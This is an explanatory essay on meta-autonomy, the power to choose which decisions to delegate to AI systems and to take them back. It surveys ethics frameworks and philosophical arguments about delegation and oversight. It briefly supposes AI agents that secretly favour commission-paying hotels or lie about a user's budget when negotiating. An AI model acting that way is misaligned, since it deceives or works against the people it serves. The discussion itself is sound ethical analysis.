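# Meta-autonomy: choosing which decisions to hand over to machines

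## What meta-autonomy means and where the term comes from

Meta-autonomy is the power to decide which decisions to make oneself, which to hand to a machine, and when to take them back. The term was introduced to the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2018 by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and several co-authors, who also call it the "decide-to-delegate" model. It is part of a wider debate about human autonomy, which has grown as software has taken over choices that people used to make, such as which route to drive or whether to approve a loan.

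The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a simple case, in which an AI agent bought a plane ticket. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user with limited supervision. This one, made by Booked AI, searched for a flight, and after the customer confirmed the flight and fare in the chat, it paid and obtained the ticket. Mastercard's software checked the payment against the customer's approval and would have stopped it if the details had not matched. Any further purchase would have required a new approval.

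The customer here decided which flight to take. The same customer could instead have told an agent to buy any morning flight below a certain price. The agent would then have chosen the flight, but only after the customer decided to let it choose. Meta-autonomy is the power to make that prior decision about who decides.

People do seem to sort decisions in this way. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 US adults with some experience of AI how much of a task they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it). Each respondent judged one scenario from each of nine areas of life. Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support the lowest, at 1.51. Even for travel, only 21.1% of answers favoured handing over the entire task. One respondent wanted an AI system to find times for an appointment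 but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8% of the usable written answers set explicit conditions like this, so the survey gives stronger evidence that people distinguish between tasks than that most of them insist on a final say.

### Human autonomy and system autonomy

When philosophers call a person autonomous, they mean that the person has an effective capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are their own. The philosopher Carina Prunkl, in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023), separates two requirements for autonomy. *Authenticity* requires that a person's beliefs and values are really their own, not the result of manipulation or other distorting influences. *Agency* requires that the person can act on them, which in turn requires meaningful options.

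Authenticity and agency can fail separately. A booking site undermines a traveller's authenticity if it exploits her anxiety until she buys a fare she would reject on calm reflection. If an automated fraud check wrongly refuses her card, her agency suffers because she knows what she wants but cannot do it. Prunkl's own examples are recommendation systems that take advantage of weaknesses in people's decision-making, which undermine authenticity, and biased algorithms that keep people from health care, which undermine agency.

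Authenticity is the harder of the two to check from outside. Prunkl cites the philosopher John Christman's test, by which a decision is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection. Prunkl concludes that to tell whether a system manipulates its users, one has to find out whether they endorse their choices when they get the chance to think them over, because watching what they do is not enough.

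Prunkl places calls for control over one's own decisions under agency, and meta-autonomy primarily belongs there. But it also depends on authenticity. If a person hands over a decision because an app has worn her down or misled her about what it will do, her power to delegate is only formal.

System autonomy, by contrast, is a machine's ability to operate without direct human control. It does not imply that the machine has values or a will of its own. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI*, argues that it resembles human autonomy only superficially, if at all, and that it has at most instrumental value, as a means to whatever task the system performs. If that is right, a machine can gain autonomy without taking it from a person. Autonomous systems can still do harm. For example, an automated loan decision may close off a large part of an applicant's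 plans. Prunkl attributes such harm to how and in what setting an organisation uses the system, rather than to the system's running by itself.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, separates an AI agent's authority, meaning the decisions it may make, from how independently it makes them. An autopilot that holds a set altitude has narrow authority but is very independent, while a travel program that may book anything but consults its user at every step has wide authority and very little independence. In meta-autonomy, delegation means that a person gives a machine authority to make or carry out a decision and keeps the authority to withdraw it.

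### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often use the image of a loop to describe how people and machines divide work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where humans are there to prevent accidents; to autonomous weapons, where they authorise grave actions; and to machine learning, where their responses help train the system.

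The weapons debate produced a clear set of definitions. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines three levels of human involvement. A human is *in the loop* if the weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. A human is *on the loop* if the weapon does these things itself while an operator watches and can override it, and *out of the loop* if it acts without any human input or interaction. In the flight booking example, the customer is in the loop if the agent can't buy the ticket until she confirms, on the loop if it buys the ticket while she watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if she neither confirms nor watches.

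Baum and Laux (2026) say in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the first two positions differ in kind. A person in the loop is needed for the process to produce any result. A person on the loop is outside the normal process but can change or stop its output, and may do so late. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) gives the example of tutors on the loop who periodically review a chatbot's conversations with students and make corrections after the conversations end.

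A person in the loop does not necessarily control the machine. Baum and Laux point out that a person who approves whatever the machine proposes supervises nothing, even if that approval is formally required. An attentive supervisor on the loop may do better. Human Rights Watch likewise counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its operator supervises it too little to make a difference. Lawyers and ethicists therefore ask for more than a human presence. Human oversight means that people who can intervene monitor the machine. Meaningful human control requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a responsible person.

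All of these terms describe a person's place in an existing arrangement, whereas meta-autonomy is the power to choose that arrangement. For example, someone might choose to be out of the loop for filtering junk mail but in the loop for anything that costs money. The closest loop-related term is "human-in-command", from the European Union expert group's 2019 guidelines, which *Human Agency and Oversight* quotes. It covers the ability to decide when and how to use an AI system in a given situation, including whether to use it at all.

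### The AI4People argument

AI4People was an initiative of the European institute Atomium-EISMD, with a scientific committee of twelve experts chaired by Floridi. Its report, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), condensed existing guidelines for AI into five principles. Four of them come from bioethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Meta-autonomy is the report's account of what the principle of autonomy requires once machines can make decisions.

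The argument starts from bioethics, where autonomy is the idea that individuals have a right to decide for themselves about their treatment. Floridi and colleagues observe that this right is most often impaired when patients lack the mental capacity to decide in their own best interests. These patients lose their decision-making power involuntarily, whereas people who adopt AI willingly cede some of theirs.

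When people lose autonomy involuntarily, respecting it means preventing the loss or making up for it. But a rule that stopped people from deliberately giving decisions away would itself override their choice. Floridi and colleagues conclude that respecting autonomy means balancing the decisions people keep against those they delegate to machines.

They then interpret the guidelines as requirements both to promote human autonomy and to restrict machine autonomy so that people can always reverse it. Their example is a pilot who can turn off the automatic pilot and regain full control of the aeroplane. In their view, both requirements are meant to protect the intrinsic value of human choice, "at least for significant decisions", and so to contain the risk of delegating too much. They propose meta-autonomy in response.

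The contrast with medicine is somewhat overstated. Patients often willingly delegate decisions by asking a doctor to do whatever the doctor thinks best, and many people are subject to AI decisions they never chose to delegate. Floridi and colleagues themselves mention automated decisions about parole and creditworthiness, where a court or bank adopts the system and the result affects a prisoner or borrower. The argument therefore applies much better to the traveller with an AI agent than to a loan applicant. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people may not even know an automated system is judging them.

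The core of the definition is that humans should always be able to "decide which decisions to take". A traveller who signed an irrevocable contract giving an agent all her future bookings would exercise this power once, but could never again decide who makes her bookings.

Under the definition, people exercise the freedom to choose where necessary and cede it where "overriding reasons, such as efficacy" may outweigh the loss of control. Losing control therefore counts against delegating a decision, even when the machine does the job better. The speed of a software agent that compares hundreds of fares in a few seconds may be reason enough for a busy traveller to give up that control, but not for one who enjoys planning the trip.

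Finally, people should in principle be able to override any delegation, which Floridi and colleagues call "deciding to decide again". The autopilot illustrates the whole definition, since the pilot chooses to engage it, has a good reason to do so, and can disengage it. Elsewhere in their report, Floridi and colleagues write that people who delegate in the wrong way may lose the ability to monitor a system while it runs, and then the ability to put right the harm it has done. These harms may accumulate as people delegate more functions.

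The argument does not fully match the definition it leads to. It rests on the value of human choice in significant decisions, which suggests that people should keep making some of them. But the definition requires only that people keep the power to choose, so a person could satisfy it while delegating nearly everything. Readers who stress the definition will regard a willing delegator as fully autonomous, while those who stress the argument will want to know which decisions she still makes.

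The fifth principle, explicability, supports the model. It combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). Floridi and colleagues connect it to autonomy by arguing that a "decision about who should decide" must draw on knowledge of how the AI would act in the person's place. Choosing between oneself and a machine means comparing two ways of reaching a decision, which requires information about both. The traveller knows roughly how she would book a trip. If she does not know that the agent favours hotels that pay it a commission, or that it accepts six-hour layovers, she cannot compare its way of booking with her own. She needs a fair idea of how the agent will behave, and a record of its past bookings may give her that better than an account of its code.

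### How the wording changed

The passage on meta-autonomy exists in three versions. The earliest, *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework* (Cowls and Floridi, 2018), is a draft of 19 June 2018 that uses the term. The AI4People report followed in November. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) restates the principle more briefly.

| | June 2018 draft | November 2018 report | 2019 restatement |
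|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | decide-or-delegate | decide-to-delegate | decide-to-delegate |
| Humans and the power to decide | "should retain" | "should always retain" | "should retain" |
| Grounds for ceding a decision | other interests, such as efficiency | overriding reasons, such as efficacy | overriding reasons, such as efficacy |
| Contrast with medical incapacity | yes | yes | no |
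| Special mention of significant decisions | yes | yes | no |
| Warning about the growth of artificial autonomy | no | no | yes |

"Decide-to-delegate" is a more accurate name for the idea than "decide-or-delegate", because it treats delegating as a decision rather than as the alternative to deciding. The grounds for delegation also became more demanding during 2018. In the draft by Cowls and Floridi, other interests only had to outweigh the loss of control, and saving time or money could presumably do that. "Overriding reasons" sounds like a stricter test, and efficacy concerns whether the job gets done, not how cheaply.

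The 2019 restatement loses some of the argument. It omits the medical contrast, which was the only support for the claim that people cede decisions willingly, and the phrase about significant decisions, which was the only hint about which choices matter most. In their place, Floridi and Cowls warn that the growth of artificial autonomy may undermine the flourishing of human autonomy. Prunkl quotes this sentence as an example of the link between the two kinds of autonomy that she goes on to question. A small addition strengthens the model. Under the 2018 version, people should be able to reverse a machine's autonomy if they need to re-establish their own. The 2019 version also lets them do so to protect their autonomy, so they need not wait until they have lost it.

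### What the definition leaves open

None of the versions specifies which reasons count as overriding, sets a threshold, or indicates who judges. The later two give only one example, efficacy. The wording is also ambiguous. "Overriding" puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to delegate, but exercising the freedom to choose "where necessary" could mean that delegation is normal and human choice needs the special reason. The strict reading, in which delegation needs the special reason, looks unrealistic for everyday decisions. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, expected to save money, or had already used AI for the same task. These motives are more ordinary than the reasons the definition seems to require. However, the findings are correlations, and a survey of preferences cannot establish what ought to count as a good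 reason.

"In principle" can also be read weakly or strongly. The weak reading requires only that an off switch exists and that somebody has permission to use it. A stronger reading would require that the person can notice the problem and act in time. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how different the two can be. Its MCAS software adjusted the stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down without warning. According to the EDPS, pilots had little insight into the system and inadequate training, and in emergencies they hesitated or struggled to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The case complicates the autopilot example and gives reason to think that explicability matters as much for taking a decision back as for handing it over.

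Taking back a delegation does not undo what the machine has already done. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) mentions an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller who was flying to Naples, Italy. The traveller could stop using the concierge immediately, but that would not refund the room. Floridi and colleagues require that people can override the delegation, but they do not say whether people must also be able to reverse its results.

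The word "humans" is also ambiguous. As Prunkl notes, it might refer to users, operators, citizens or everyone, and the demands on design and governance would differ radically in each case. Even in the flight booking, the customer approved the ticket, but the companies behind the service had decided to ask her.

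## How ethical frameworks use the idea

Floridi and colleagues based their account of autonomy on a comparison of six sets of AI principles written by others, in which they counted 47 principles. They found that four of the six sets state autonomy explicitly. The other two, from the engineers' association IEEE and the Partnership on AI (a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations), do not. The four statements of autonomy have quite different requirements, and only one is about people choosing to delegate.

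### The four statements behind AI4People

The "Human Control" principle from Asilomar comes closest to meta-autonomy. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, drew it up with participants in a January 2017 conference. Under this principle, people decide "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" in pursuit of objectives that humans have set.

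The phrase about objectives adds a limit that the definition of meta-autonomy lacks, which is that people must choose the ends even if they hand over the means. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, observes that most people let Google Maps choose their route, and asks whether they would let a car choose their destination. Even in this example, ends are hard to separate from means. If the car works out that its passenger wants to eat and picks a restaurant, it has chosen her destination, which is also a means of getting lunch.

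Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, told Conn that it isn't clear what would violate the principle, because people build every AI system and so have in some sense delegated whatever it decides. He reads the principle as letting a machine make individual decisions as long as people have decided that it will. Someone who controls a walking robot doesn't choose where each foot lands, but has accepted that the robot will. This works for footsteps because the robot's options are narrow. With a more flexible machine, Greene asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" An employee free to solve a problem in any way knows, without being told, not to break the law or spend all the company's money. By the same reasoning, a traveller who tells an agent to arrange her trip has not obviously decided that it may cancel a meeting to fit in a flight.

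The experts Conn interviewed also disagreed about how much supervision the principle requires. John Havens, who ran IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, wanted humans in the loop until evidence showed that leaving them out is usually beneficial. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought the right amount of control depends on the decision.

The draft of the Montréal Declaration, which followed a forum in November 2017, states that AI development should promote the autonomy of all human beings and "control … the autonomy of computer systems", as quoted by Floridi and colleagues. The draft therefore calls for control over computers even if people would prefer to let them run freely.

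The final Montréal Declaration (2018) dropped that wording. The Université de Montréal and the Fonds de recherche du Québec released it on 4 December 2018, eight days after the AI4People report appeared (*Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). According to Pressenza, public consultation had by then expanded the draft's seven values into ten principles. The second, respect for autonomy, aims to increase "people's control over their lives and their surroundings", as quoted in a set of reading notes, *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Because the principle now concerns control over one's life rather than over computers, a system that runs without supervision could meet it by leaving its user more in charge of how she lives. A separate principle holds that AI must not lessen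 human responsibility "when decisions must be made".

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, wrote in March 2018 that autonomous systems must not impair people's freedom "to set their own standards and norms" and to live by them. That freedom concerns people's values more than who makes a particular decision. A recommendation system that gradually changes what a person wants might impair it even if she makes every choice herself, while an agent that books all her travel would leave it intact.

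The fourth statement, from the AI committee of the UK House of Lords in April 2018, prohibits ever giving an AI system "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive". This rule protects potential victims, whereas meta-autonomy protects the person who delegates. A commander who willingly let a machine choose whom to attack would be exercising meta-autonomy but breaking the rule. The word "deceive" extends the rule to more ordinary cases, such as an agent that lies about its user's budget to get a lower price.

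Meta-autonomy is closer to a selection from these statements than a summary of what they share, although Floridi and colleagues present it as their common point. The power to choose comes from Asilomar, and the restriction on machine autonomy from the Montréal draft. None of the four statements, as they quote them, mentions taking a decision back, so the requirement that people can override any delegation, which separates meta-autonomy from a single, final handover, is largely their own contribution.

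Unlike the definition, the AI4People recommendations include something like the Lords' prohibition. One recommendation is to assess, with public participation and regard to existing law, which tasks and decisions people should *not* delegate to AI. Together, the definition and this recommendation suggest that a society sets the outer limits on delegation and individuals choose within them.

### Choice and supervision in later frameworks

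The later text that most closely resembles the AI4People definition is a paragraph in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which the General Conference adopted on 23 November 2021 for member states to apply voluntarily. In it, UNESCO accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy" but insists that "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". The paragraph does not use the term meta-autonomy, but it shares the word "efficacy" and the idea of ceding control with the AI4People definition.

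UNESCO's version drops the word "overriding", so ordinary efficacy seems to be reason enough to delegate. But it confines delegation to limited contexts, which would exclude handing all one's affairs to a general-purpose agent. Unlike the definition, it also states that people should not, "as a rule", cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. "As a rule" allows for exceptions, which the paragraph does not describe.

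Another paragraph calls for "final human determination" when a decision may be irreversible, hard to reverse, or a matter of life and death. This partly addresses the problem of the non-refundable hotel in Naples, since UNESCO's rule, taken literally, would have required a person to confirm the booking. The drafters probably had graver matters in mind, as the same paragraph deals with human rights, social scoring and mass surveillance. Still, the rule makes human involvement depend on whether people can undo the result, whereas Floridi and colleagues ask only whether people can withdraw the delegation.

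Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona report in *The forgotten human autonomy in Machine Learning* that UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology proposed in 2019 that humans keep control at all times. They take this to mean that an educated person or group would monitor AI continuously. UNESCO's final Recommendation is less strict, calling for thorough monitoring "as appropriate", and it extends human oversight to include oversight by the public.

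The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI instead asked, in its 2019 guidelines, that the division of work between people and machines leave "meaningful opportunity for human choice". In the passage, which *Respect for human autonomy* reproduces, the group explains that this means securing human oversight over the work processes in AI systems.

But choice and oversight are different. A bank employee who monitors a system that assesses loans provides human oversight, but the applicant has no more choice than before. A person who lets a filter delete her junk mail unseen has made a choice but oversees nothing. The group's position is sounder in a later passage, quoted in *Human Agency and Oversight*, which lists support for the user's agency and human oversight as separate requirements.

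Health care has the strictest wording. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance on AI for health in June 2021 (WHO, 2021), and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) reissued it a year later. Under the reissued text, humans "should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions" (ITU, 2022). This still leaves room for delegation, because the examples that follow include deciding whether to use AI for a particular decision and varying how much discretion people keep, both exercises of meta-autonomy. Oversight may depend on the risk but should always be meaningful, so a clinician may choose how closely to supervise a system but should not stop supervising it.

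The WHO guidance is also clearer than AI4People about who holds these powers. Patients can refuse at the start by withholding informed consent, and health services should not deny essential care to those who do. Clinicians should be able to override the system later, so that its autonomy is "intrinsically reversible", a phrase that also appears in the AI4People report.

Going by these passages, the frameworks compare as follows.

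| Framework | Delegation by choice | Continuing supervision | Delegation ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar (2017) | yes, for objectives people have chosen | not stated | none stated |
| Montréal draft (2017) | not stated | control over computers' autonomy | none stated |
| European Group on Ethics (2018) | not stated | not stated | whatever impairs people's freedom to live by their own norms |
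| Lords committee (2018) | not stated | not stated | power to hurt, destroy or deceive |
| AI4People (2018) | yes, for overriding reasons | not in the definition, but people must be able to override | for society to assess |
| EU expert group (2019) | "meaningful opportunity" for choice | yes | none stated |
| UNESCO (2021) | yes, in limited contexts | monitoring as appropriate | life-and-death decisions, as a rule |
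| WHO (2021) | yes, case by case | yes, according to risk | uses that violate human rights |

### From a power to choose to a duty to supervise

The three latest frameworks all combine the choice to delegate with some supervision, as do scholars who use the term meta-autonomy. The researcher Erik Hermann used the term, or the principle behind it, in two articles in 2021.

Hermann (2021), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good*, describes autonomy as self-determination and the power to decide, including whether to decide, "in an uncoerced way". The AI4People definition does not mention coercion, but the addition matters in marketing, where companies use AI to divide customers into groups, choose which ones to target, and tailor offers to them. The company delegates these tasks, but the customer whose purchases the system is trying to influence may have delegated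 nothing. The company could therefore have complete meta-autonomy, with the power to adopt, monitor and switch off its targeting software, while the customer has none. The requirement that nobody coerce her protects her, but it does not give her the power to delegate.

The second article, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence in Chemical Research and Development* (Hermann, Hermann and Tremblay, 2021), concerns oversight rather than choice. It describes how AI could help develop pesticides. Researchers would specify the properties they want. AI would then design molecules, predict how they behave, rank the best candidates and propose reactions for making them, and laboratory experiments would follow. The example is deliberately difficult, because pesticides protect harvests but also reduce biodiversity and can harm people.

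Hermann and colleagues quote the decide-to-delegate model and write in the next sentence that autonomy requires both human agency and human oversight. They base this on a separate review of AI ethics tools by Jessica Morley, Floridi and others. They want people involved throughout, from framing the research question to evaluating the AI's proposals, but also allow steps that AI performs alone or shares with people.

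Their case for oversight rests mainly on moral judgement and accountability, not on the researcher's power to choose. They argue that chemists find it hard to judge what a new substance will mean for everyone it affects, and that AI finds it harder still because machines are only beginning to acquire any capacity for moral judgement. They also want someone to be accountable. They conclude that humans should stay in the loop "for the time being", especially where the research is ethically controversial. This case for oversight would weaken if machines became better judges. The case for meta-autonomy would not, because if human choice has intrinsic value, people should keep the power to choose however good the machines become.

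The definition alone does not require people to supervise the machines they delegate to. A person who lets an agent reorder her groceries and never checks the orders may fully meet it, as long as she has a good reason and can stop the agent. A rule requiring her to check each order would take away one of the choices that meta-autonomy is meant to protect.

The best argument for deriving oversight from the definition is that the power to override is of little use to someone who doesn't know that anything is going wrong. But this argument supports requiring only the means of supervision, such as a record of what the agent has done or an alert when it does something unusual. The shopper must be able to find out that the agent has started buying the wrong milk. It doesn't follow that she must keep watch, and an occasional look at the bill would probably be enough.

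Pesticides are different because a chemist who doesn't check the AI's work puts farm workers, neighbours and wildlife at risk. The duty to supervise comes from what the chemist owes to them, which in the AI4People scheme falls under non-maleficence, justice and accountability. Floridi and colleagues do say that some important decisions should remain "at least partly subject to human supervision and choice", but in a passage about keeping control over powerful technology, before they introduce meta-autonomy. So Hermann and colleagues have a good case for oversight in chemical research, but the decide-to-delegate model contributes little to it.

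### What guidelines mean by autonomy

Part of the problem is that "autonomy" covers several demands. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl finds that some documents leave it undefined, including the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery and the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI. Others give it different meanings. The EU expert group takes it to rule out unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) refers to a "capacity for human determination", while Floridi and Cowls refer to human decision-making power.

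These meanings of autonomy call for different measures. Prunkl contrasts protecting people from online manipulation, such as Cambridge Analytica's attempt to influence voters, with giving the passenger of a driverless car authority over most of its functions. A ban on manipulative advertising would not give the passenger any control over the car, and a passenger with full control could still be shown manipulative advertising on its screen. A government could therefore adopt a principle of autonomy and act on it conscientiously without changing people's power to delegate.

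Prunkl's handful of prominent examples shows that the meanings vary, but not how common each one is. Autonomy may also be less central to guidelines than its place in AI4People suggests. Jobin and colleagues' review of 84 documents, cited in Hermann's marketing article, found five principles in more than half of them, and autonomy was not one of the five. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy.

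Accounts of the same document can differ depending on which sentence they select. Prunkl represents the European Group on Ethics by its call for "control over and knowledge about autonomous systems", while Floridi and colleagues chose its sentence about people's own norms. Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, sets out how eleven texts treat autonomy. For Asilomar, Hofmann quotes a principle about aligning AI with human values instead of the one about delegation, so anyone relying on this overview would not learn that the Asilomar principles mention delegation. For Montréal, Hofmann quotes the superseded draft wording next to a sentence on letting people fulfil "their own moral objectives". The entry for AI4People gives the definition of meta-autonomy but not the name.

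Hofmann describes the selection as unsystematic, but it adds some useful contrasts. The OECD includes autonomy in a long list of values. Microsoft's principles address it only indirectly, through requirements that systems be understandable, secure and respectful of privacy, and OpenAI's Charter does not address it. Hofmann also uses "artificial autonomy" for the ways AI changes human autonomy, whereas Floridi and Cowls use it for the autonomy of machines.

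Recent work on AI agents has made the question of delegation more pressing but has not settled on a vocabulary. *The Battle for Autonomy in the Age of Illusions* asks what happens to human autonomy when agents manage information and carry out tasks for people with almost no friction. Esade's *AI governance must ask the right questions to protect human autonomy* presents a framework that treats autonomy as a design property of AI. Its opening example is a person who checks the time on her phone and ends up watching videos for half an hour. That is mainly a problem of authenticity, because she never decided to let the app take up that time. The WHO's 2025 guidance on large multi-modal models, which handle text, images and other kinds of data, is part of a larger body of guidance. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* summarizes that body of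 guidance as protecting people's ability to make informed decisions.

The supply-chain framework *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* comes closer to meta-autonomy, though it does not use the term either. It distinguishes an agent's authority from its independence, and anyone who delegates to an agent has to settle both. For example, a company could let an agent reorder stock without asking but require approval before it changes supplier. The framework lets the person who delegates express the choice more precisely, but someone could specify both in full without indicating who was entitled to set them.

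## The case that choosing to delegate is an exercise of autonomy

The most permissive view of delegation is that a person who freely hands a decision to a machine loses no autonomy, because delegating is one of the ways she runs her own life. Prunkl argues for this with an example. Sarah, who is unusually busy, asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. He buys either what he likes best or, ideally, what he thinks she would need or like. Prunkl doubts that Sarah has given up any autonomy, because nobody forced her to ask John or is forcing her to eat what he bought.

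Prunkl concludes that people don't give up autonomy when they delegate a task voluntarily and with informed consent, and that this holds for AI systems almost exactly as it does for friends. She is arguing against the idea that autonomy passes from people to machines. Bayouth, Nourbakhsh and Thorpe, for instance, wrote of a possible "transfer" of human autonomy in a 1997 paper on vehicle design. Sarah's case doesn't fit that idea because, although John now decides what goes into the basket, she is no less able to live by her own values than before.

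Prunkl argues more broadly that there is no inherent trade-off between human autonomy and system autonomy. Whether or not an AI system runs by itself, it can damage a person's authenticity by manipulating her, or support it by helping her think through a complicated decision and notice her biases. Prunkl assesses the effect on agency by asking whether the system reduces the freedoms and opportunities that a society considers fundamental.

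The example also shows that autonomy does not depend on good results. If John buys only his own favourites, Sarah eats worse that week and delegating to him may have been a mistake, but it was still her choice and she is no less autonomous.

Sarah's case is favourable, though, because she knows John well, sees the groceries the same evening, and can do the shopping herself next week. A traveller who lets an agent make all her bookings may know much less about her delegate and find out about its errors much later. Some AI systems are also unpredictable, which Prunkl herself mentions as a source of risk and which makes informed consent harder to give. She shows that delegation need not reduce autonomy, but not how often real delegations meet her two conditions.

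### Endorsing one's own dependence

The judgement about Sarah needs a theory, and one may come from philosophers who ask what makes a motive a person's own. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt is most interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. His unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want the craving to move him to act. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he does not identify with.

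Suppose a traveller wants to compare fares herself until midnight but also wants to let an agent book. If she wants the second desire to win, and it does, she acts on a motive she identifies with, regardless of how many flights she picks herself. By Frankfurt's standard, she would be less in charge of herself if she kept comparing fares against her own wish to stop, even though she would be making every decision.

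Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) applies a similar idea to dependence on other people. Dworkin defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. He denies that autonomy requires independence, and argues that it depends on how people come to accept their ties to others. If autonomy did require independence, nobody could autonomously enter a monastery or join an army, and loyalty to a friend or trust in an expert would count against a person's autonomy.

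One of Dworkin's examples is Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens. He gives up some liberty in order to act on the preference he endorses, much like someone who sets her phone to block shopping sites after eleven at night. But the example goes further than meta-autonomy, because Odysseus tells his men to ignore any later order to untie him, while Floridi and colleagues require that people can always override a delegation. If autonomy depends on endorsement alone, arrangements that the decide-to-delegate model rules out can therefore count as autonomous. Anyone who defends that view also has to address John Stuart Mill's extreme case of a person who sells himself into slavery.

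Dworkin also treats autonomy as a feature of how someone lives over a long period, more than of single acts. On this view, the monk does not lose his autonomy each time he obeys the abbot. But a person who delegates thousands of decisions can't secure her autonomy for good with one voluntary act at the start. She has to remain able to reflect on the arrangement and change it. The theory supports willing delegation on that condition, which is close to requiring that she keep the power to decide again.

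### When deferring serves one's own reasons

Endorsement helps to show that a delegation is the person's own. Whether it is also sensible depends on how well it serves her. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2006) asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. He revises and defends his earlier answer, the "service conception", which holds that an authority is justified by its service to the people under it.

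The conception has three central conditions. First, a person must be likely to better follow the reasons that already apply to her by trying to follow the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Second, getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. Third, the authority must base its directives on reasons that apply to the people it directs.

A business traveller has reasons to arrive before her meeting, spend little and avoid long layovers. If an agent finds flights that satisfy these reasons more reliably than she would, it meets the first condition. An agent that favours airlines paying it a commission fails the third, because the commission is not one of her reasons. If she is instead planning her honeymoon and wants to work out the route with her partner, the second condition fails even if the agent would plan a better trip.

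Raz also holds that an authority's directive should replace the person's own weighing of the reasons, not be added as one more reason to weigh. Delegation has value for the same reason. If the traveller redoes every comparison and accepts the agent's choice only when she agrees with it, she ends up with the flights she would have chosen anyway.

Raz's conception of authority applies to machines only in part. He is concerned with demands that people submit to another's will, such as those a government makes. An AI agent has no standing to make such demands, and its user can stop using it. The part that applies is the idea that a person can serve her own reasons by letting something else weigh them for her.

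Raz's three conditions are not enough to defend delegation by choice, because they can hold without anyone's consent. If a system tracked a person's reasons better than she could, it might meet all three even though her employer had imposed it on her. The defense therefore needs two separate arguments. Frankfurt and Dworkin explain why a delegation can be the person's own, and Raz explains why it can be a good idea.

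### When requiring a choice is paternalistic

If a person can exercise autonomy by delegating, then stopping her from delegating interferes with her autonomy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this argument about choices in general in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014). Many people would rather have an institution they trust choose their health or retirement plan, and may be willing to pay a good deal for it. Sunstein calls it "choice-requiring paternalism" when an employer insists that they choose anyway, on the ground that choosing is good for them.

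In a companion essay, *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism* (2014), Sunstein mentions that people may not want to choose because they lack time and information, know they are biased, dislike choosing, or fear regret or responsibility for a bad outcome. These reasons need not reflect confusion or weakness. A person who knows she is too optimistic about her future health may have a good reason to let someone else pick her insurance.

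Institutions can also require people to choose. Australia penalises people who do not vote, and a car rental company may withhold the keys until the customer has made a choice about insurance. An AI agent that won't complete a purchase until its user confirms each item likewise makes a choice the condition of a service. If the user would rather have said once that anything under $50 is fine, these confirmations override her choice about which decisions to make herself.

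Sunstein accepts that requiring a choice may be right where people need to learn or to develop their own preferences, and where choosing for themselves does not lead them into more or larger errors. The requirement is also paternalistic only if it is meant to benefit the chooser. If a hospital makes doctors confirm each prescription that a program proposes, it can defend the rule as a protection for patients, and a doctor's wish to delegate would be a much weaker objection.

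Sunstein favours a compromise called "simplified active choosing", in which an institution asks people whether they want to choose for themselves or rely on a default, such as a standard set of privacy settings. This is very close to what meta-autonomy requires, since people first choose who will make the decision. But as Sunstein admits, some people don't want to answer even that question. An agent that asked its user before every purchase whether she wanted to decide for herself would fully preserve her meta-autonomy but save her hardly any effort.

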